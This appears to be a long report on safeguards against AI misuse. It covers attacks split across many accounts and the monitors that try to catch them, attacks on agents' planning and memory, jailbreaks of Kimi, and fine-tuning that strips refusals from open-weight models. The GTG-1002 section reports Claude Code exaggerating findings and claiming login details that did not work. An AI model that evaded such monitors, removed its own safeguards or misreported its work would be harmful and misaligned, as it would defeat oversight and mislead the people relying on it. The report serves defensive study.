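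Glukhov and Han's team hope AI safety will develop as data privacy did. Removing names from medical or commercial records seemed to make them anonymous, until researchers identified people by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy solved much of that problem by adding controlled noise to published results. But withholding 99% of a model's answers makes it useless, while a statistician can still use a slightly noisy average.

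### Looking for the task across conversations

Developers can look at several requests together. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, by measuring the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of a divided task. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

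The researchers then let a classifier read a user's history. If it reads only recent messages, an attacker can hide suspicious ones by sending enough harmless ones afterward. So the researchers kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Mixing in harmless messages still caused many more false alarms, and an attacker can escape their history by opening a new account.

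In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack spread over many accounts. A supervising model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave separate GPT-5.2 agents small jobs that looked like ordinary engineering. The supervisor solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one agent's work at a time caught nearly every task divided within one conversation, but only about 20% of the attacks spread over separate accounts.

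Their new monitor gives every request a suspicion score and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters and adds the request to the nearest one, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. A language model reads them together when their highest scores pass a threshold:

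s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > T.

Several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review even if none would do so alone. About 99% of requests skip the slow step and have almost no delay. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that read conversations separately. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variations of the same prompt from different accounts.

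The simulation had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A public chatbot probably has a far larger share of harmless traffic, so the monitor's advantage could be even smaller there.

### When the accounts have no visible connection

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different component of a hacking tool. They could belong to one attacker or to three unrelated programmers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a monitor can't distinguish these cases if the requests, times and account details are the same. The monitor has to make the same decisions in both cases, so it either lets the attacker finish or blocks an innocent programmer.

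The share of honest requests a monitor must refuse to stop such attacks depends on how honest users behave. If they ask for the same components repeatedly from recognisable accounts, the monitor can be stricter with new accounts. In one calculation, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of honest requests for those components. If every honest request also came from a new account, it would have to refuse 17.5%.

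These figures allow each person one attempt. If people can try up to R times, the share of attacks that even the ideal monitor stops is at most

β / (d × [R − (R − 1) × β]), or 100% if that is smaller.

Here β is the share of honest requests that the monitor refuses, and d is the share of honest tasks it would have to block completely to stop every attack. If d is 0.8% and β is 1%, the monitor can stop all attacks when R is 1, 63% of them when R is 2, and 8% when R is 16.

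Much of this fall comes from how the formula counts refusals. An honest user who is refused on all 16 attempts at a task counts as 16 refusals. Sun and colleagues also show that R disappears from the formula if the developer instead limits the share of honest tasks that are refused on every attempt. A developer might well prefer that measure, since refusing one person 16 times affects fewer people than refusing 16 people once each.

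Sun's team also tested ten monitors on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same components. Each monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None could reliably stop attacks within those limits. In the main test, even the best monitor let 97.6% of attacks through on the first attempt. In an easier test, one simple filter initially let through 9% of attacks and another let through none, but after one reworded attempt, about 99% succeeded against each filter.

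Even a monitor that perfectly identified the components each request supplied didn't solve the problem. When it combined all users' requests in a single record, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the honest requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests but stopped no attacks from fresh accounts.

One of the ten monitors was a version of the clustering system by Brown and colleagues, and it blocked nothing at the permitted threshold. The two teams' results conflict less than this suggests, because Brown and Bhargav's team hid their attacks in ordinary coding and web traffic, while Sun's team included thousands of honest requests for exactly what the attacker wanted. No public data shows which mix is more realistic. The language models that judged requests in Sun's tests were also small and read at most 400 characters of each request. A better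 judge would probably recognise more dangerous components, but it still couldn't identify who was combining the answers.

### When the harm is an action

A chatbot's prohibited answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but an agent can run code, send messages or spend money itself. For an agent, the output y therefore includes its actions:

y = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, r),

where each a is an action, such as a tool call or a note saved to memory, o is its result, and r is the final reply. If an agent transfers stolen money and then apologises for being unable to help, a filter on r is too late to get the money back.

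AgentHarm, an early benchmark from 2024, gives agents harmful tasks that take several tool calls. In its tests, leading models of the time often complied without a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues point out that the benchmark is only in English, excludes attacks that develop over several messages, and uses tools made for the test.

For their September 2026 survey, they used AgentHarm to compare what happened inside an agent with its final replies. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the replies, while another small model chose the tools. One attack aimed at the agent's planning and another planted harmful material in its memory. They also tested Self-Eval, a defence in which the model checks its own answer:

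| Condition | Harmful final replies | Unsafe plans or memories |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% of plans |
| Attack on planning | 11.5% | 91.5% of plans |
| Attack on planning, with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% of plans |
| Attack on memory | 17.3% | 93.2% of memories |
| Attack on memory, with Self-Eval | 0% | 95.7% of memories |

The attack on planning made nearly all the plans unsafe, and Self-Eval did nothing to correct them. Self-Eval also increased the time per task under that attack from 122 to 503 seconds. By the usual measure, however, the attack failed completely and Self-Eval was a perfect defence.

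An unsafe plan harms nobody unless the agent acts on it, so the tool calls matter more. The survey's judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 68% of task-related tool use unsafe under the attack on planning and 79% when Self-Eval was on. But the rate was 75% without an attack, so these figures don't show that the attack made the agent's actions worse. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, in which case 13.5% and 11.5% differ by one task. The results are good evidence that final replies are a poor measure of an agent's safety, but weak evidence about how often larger agents cause harm.

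Some newer defences check actions before they happen. Progent, for example, compares each tool call with a list of permitted tools and inputs, and asks for approval before extending the list. This works best when the user is honest and the attack comes from a web page or document, as in prompt injection. A user who wants to misuse an agent may approve the extra permissions, unless the developer controls them. Checking steps one at a time also has the same weakness as filtering requests one at a time. Mia's team note that AgentSpec, which enforces rules as an agent runs, doesn't predict dangers that emerge only after several steps.

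### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of the report, a separate program split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

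Anthropic said only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It also acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have login details that didn't work.

Security researchers outside the company questioned how autonomous the operation had been. Some said the figure didn't match their experience of how unreliable such agents were. Others objected that the report left out technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that defenders normally share so that others can check an account and look for the same intruder. The attackers had also relied largely on common, freely available hacking tools, so critics suspected that AI had sped up familiar work without making anything new possible.

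These objections are reasonable, since a percentage of "the work" is hard to interpret when choosing the target may matter more than running a hundred scans. But they mostly concern how much Claude contributed, and even a modest contribution would show the problem for refusal. If the jobs looked like those of a legitimate security firm, a model that refused them would also have refused real firms. Evidence from several sessions exposed the campaign, which supports monitoring across conversations, though some intrusions had already succeeded by then.

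### Verified access for professionals

Judging a whole conversation catches an attacker who makes every request within it, and linking accounts can catch one who leaves traces connecting them. Neither method shows whether users have permission to do the security work they ask for help with. Anthropic therefore wants to limit high-risk security work to "known good actors", as it already does with Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI plans to extend access to less restricted cybersecurity functions through its Daybreak programme.

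Verifying users lets a developer allow professional testers to do work that it would refuse from a stranger. It also makes new identities harder to obtain, which Sun and colleagues consider one of the few ways to stop attackers from spreading a task over unconnected accounts. But the barrier has to be substantial. Their harmful tasks had about four components each, so an attacker who could buy verified accounts for $50 each could use a different account for each component for about $200.

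Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish what they are authorised to do. A tester may have permission to break into one company's network but not its competitor's. A developer could limit access to named systems for a fixed period, but it would have to check who owns them. Verified users can also misuse their access or have their accounts stolen. Verification may be weakest against states, which can vouch for their own scientists and create convincing employers. Checking only professional credentials might have let through the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases.

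Even verified professionals may not get everything they need. Anthropic prohibits some techniques outright, including ways of evading security software, while acknowledging that defenders use them regularly.

### Privacy and fairness

Monitoring across conversations requires storing them, and a hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that nobody would do so. Anthropic says that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Linking accounts is more intrusive, because in the clustering system a person's messages can become evidence about a stranger who asked for similar things. People who know this may avoid asking legitimate questions about their health, their employer or their government.

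Sun's team mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible solution. These would let someone prove they were a licensed professional without giving their name. But if the same person could appear as a new anonymous professional each time, the developer still could not link their requests. The credential would have to give each person one lasting pseudonym, so that the developer could tell that the same person had sent a hundred requests without knowing who that person was.

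Linking accounts can be unfair to people who share a network or an intermediary. If a monitor treats all the students at a university as one user, their unrelated questions may together resemble an attack. Mistakes would fall mostly on people whose work involves sensitive requests, such as security testers, as they do with classifiers that check one conversation.

Verified access helps those testers only if the developer accepts their credentials. A large security company can easily show that it is legitimate. An independent researcher, a student or someone in a country the developer doesn't serve may be just as honest but have no institution to vouch for them. Developers could accept other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reporting software flaws, but beginners won't have one.

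## Models whose weights are public

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could shut the model off within hours because its customers never had a copy. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't shut off copies that others have downloaded.

### What an attacker can do with the weights

Classifiers, monitoring and bans depend on the user's messages passing through a company's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out, even if the developer published them with the model. Nobody else sees the conversation, so there are no logs to search and no account to ban. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that limiting who may use the model doesn't work either once the weights are public.

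When a model's weights are public, the remaining safeguards are those in the model itself, mainly refusal, and an attacker can train those away. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that a very small amount of further training made 15 open-weight models more likely to comply with many kinds of harmful request, but that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments. Most businesses that download a model don't want to remove its refusals, so refusal training can work well for them and still fail against someone who wants to remove them.

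A release is also permanent. When Anthropic retrained its classifier after the Amazon report, every Fable 5 user got the new version. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version too, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The main practical obstacle for an attacker is hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. An attacker can rent servers, but that costs money and leaves a record with the company that owns them. Smaller models run on a single graphics card.

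### Jailbreaking and tampering

Published definitions differ on whether changing a model's weights counts as a jailbreak. The boundary is harder to draw for open-weight models, because an attacker can go beyond typing a prompt without changing the weights. They can remove the system prompt, write the start of the reply, or alter the activations while the model runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that such methods may require far fewer resources than fine-tuning for people who host a model themselves, so a defence that resists only fine-tuning is incomplete.

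It seems clearest to call a prompt that defeats an open-weight model's refusal a jailbreak, and to call changes to the model or its internal workings tampering. The two threats require different evidence from the developer. For a jailbreak, the developer has to show how hard it is to get prohibited help from a fixed system S. For tampering, it has to show what the attacker could build. If M(c) is the set of systems someone can make from the weights by spending c, the relevant measure is

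D(c) = max over S′ in M(c) of Pr[J(S′(g), g) = true],

where g is the prohibited help, which the attacker can now request openly, and J is the judge. If refusal is the only safeguard and costs little to remove, D(c) is roughly the model's ability to do the task. A developer should therefore measure that ability with the safeguards removed before it publishes the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing this thoroughly in 2025. Meta, for example, generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

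### Training that resists tampering

One defence is to train the model so that fine-tuning can't easily bring the harmful abilities back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR. It first pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random values, much as circuit breakers disrupt them. It then simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, and searches for weights θ that minimise roughly

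average over simulated attacks a of L(a(θ)) + b × K(θ).

Here a(θ) is the model after the attack, L is high if that model has recovered the dangerous knowledge, K is high if the model before the attack has lost ordinary abilities, and b sets the balance between L and K. This works like adversarial training, except that the simulated attacks change the weights instead of the prompt. The designers tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment to the weights.

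*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. In the original tests, a model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the order of the examples and ran the attack five times. In two of the settings, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the original without the defence. TAR also failed when they varied the randomness this way.

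The first tests were misleading because an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result. Small changes, such as different fine-tuning software or a different format for the test questions, could also make a defence look much weaker. Models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous information often still contained it in a form that was easy to recover.

Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may make attacks harder for some attackers, but they want developers to make narrower claims. They compare such claims to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means withstanding an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could rate a model similarly, by the amount of fine-tuning, the data and the number of tries it withstood. But unlike a burglar, who has limited time with the safe, someone with a model's weights can practise on copies for as long as they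 like.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and found that these defences were largely unsuccessful. According to the paper, it is also hard to tell which defences are promising because studies use such different attacks and measures.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning mostly recovers knowledge that is still in the model, the alternative is to keep the model from learning that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory.

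A two-stage filter removed biology related to weapons from the training data. First, a keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged. A milder version used the classifier only in the final part of training, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

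The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored near chance on the second test, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

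They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breakers, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could easily afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good training data to be harder. They cite an estimate that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop many novices, but a state could pay it, and once anyone shared such a dataset, other attackers could get it for free.

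Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions when given passages containing the answers. Circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien's team point out that someone who can find the passage can read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the model is small and mostly repeats what it reads, but less so if it can explain a hundred papers and apply them to a new problem.

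The team also tried teaching the models false biology, which didn't suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. Outside biology, other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien's team suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Offensive cyber skills are probably hard to filter out, because they depend heavily on ordinary programming ability.

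The models tested were small and not competitive with others of their size. The experiments don't rule out that a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Filtering the training data is still the most promising of these defences for open-weight models, since it leaves the attacker less to recover. A company with a closed model could also use it, and give trusted users a separate database of the missing material.

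### What testers found in Kimi

Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a summary of a BBC report, the models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would suggest other harmful topics without being asked.

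Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, then published its findings on September 12. It said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked for comment that month. Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny, and began an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests, which could well be true of plain requests.

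The case shows that the models failed to refuse, but not that their advice on biological weapons or assassinations would help an attacker. The researchers did not establish whether the advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Garraghan called the jailbroken model "inventive and creative", but inventiveness is not evidence that a weapon design is correct.

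Much of the evidence concerns Moonshot's hosted service. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email, so Mindgard probably tested K3 through the service. Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Kimi's infrastructure and connect to the internet. That would be a weakness in the service, which Moonshot could fix by isolating or removing the model's tools. Someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer would gain no access to Moonshot's systems.

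Moonshot can block Mindgard's jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't update copies of the model that other people have downloaded. Those people also don't need the jailbreak if they can train the model not to refuse. Even excellent safeguards on the hosted service wouldn't prevent this.

Government testers provide better evidence of what K3 can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it in 20 on average.

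The testers also had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. K3 could still be dangerous to a small business with weak security.

### How far open models trail

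In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI got these figures by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the longer simulated network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, compared with about $85 for either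 version of Opus.

The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks of various abilities, puts the gap at roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which could make open models look better than they are.

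If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed models, they would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities between about January and April 2027. This estimate is only rough, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

### The weakest capable model

FAR.AI's argument that the weakest widely available model endangers everyone depends on how capable that model is. Let F(m) be how often model m completes a harmful task once its safeguards are out of the way, and k(m) the cost of getting past them. An attacker with a budget of c can then achieve

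max F(m) over all models with k(m) ≤ c.

Suppose a well-defended closed model would succeed at a harmful task 60% of the time without its safeguards, and an open model succeeds 35% of the time with almost no effort from the attacker. The closed model's safeguards then lower the attacker's success rate by at most 25 percentage points. Once an open model also reaches 60%, those safeguards no longer lower the attacker's success rate on that task.

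Attackers don't always need the weights. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's built-in safeguards. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged for anyone with API access. The argument therefore also applies to poorly defended closed models, including those for which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks at low cost.

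The argument that refused users can switch to a model with public weights is strongest for determined attackers, such as the platform developer in Anthropic's chikungunya case, who switched models after a block. But many people who want prohibited help, perhaps including most of those who asked ChatGPT about poisons, don't compare models, so a refusal from the one they already use may be enough to stop them.

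The argument also fails for abilities that no weakly protected model has, which are often the most dangerous ones. Safeguards on the best closed models can keep these abilities from the public until a weakly protected model catches up. AISI describes the months before then as a chance for defenders to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws first. It is less clear what a few months would achieve in biology, where developing a vaccine or improving disease surveillance can take much longer.

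### The case for releasing weights

AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, which helps hospitals and law firms that can't let a provider store their conversations. Organisations can also adapt the model to their own work and pay only for computing. They can rely on it staying the same, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access overnight.

Much of the research on why refusal fails has also depended on open weights. Arditi and colleagues couldn't have found the refusal direction with only chat access to a model, and AISI uses open models for some of its own safety work. O'Brien's team add that open models make AI more transparent and keep it from being concentrated in a few companies. If only those companies could study their models, outsiders would have to take many of their safety claims on trust.

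*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes that a model's degree of openness depend on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context. This seems better than treating all open releases alike. A model that adds little to what people can already download creates little new risk, even if its refusals are easy to remove. The developer of a model with new and dangerous abilities could first offer it through a service, let outsiders test it with its safeguards removed, and delay or withhold the weights if the results were bad.

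Moonshot left only 11 days between K3's launch on July 16 and the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on July 23, based on a limited set of cyber tests. A longer interval would have allowed more tests, including in biology, while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights.
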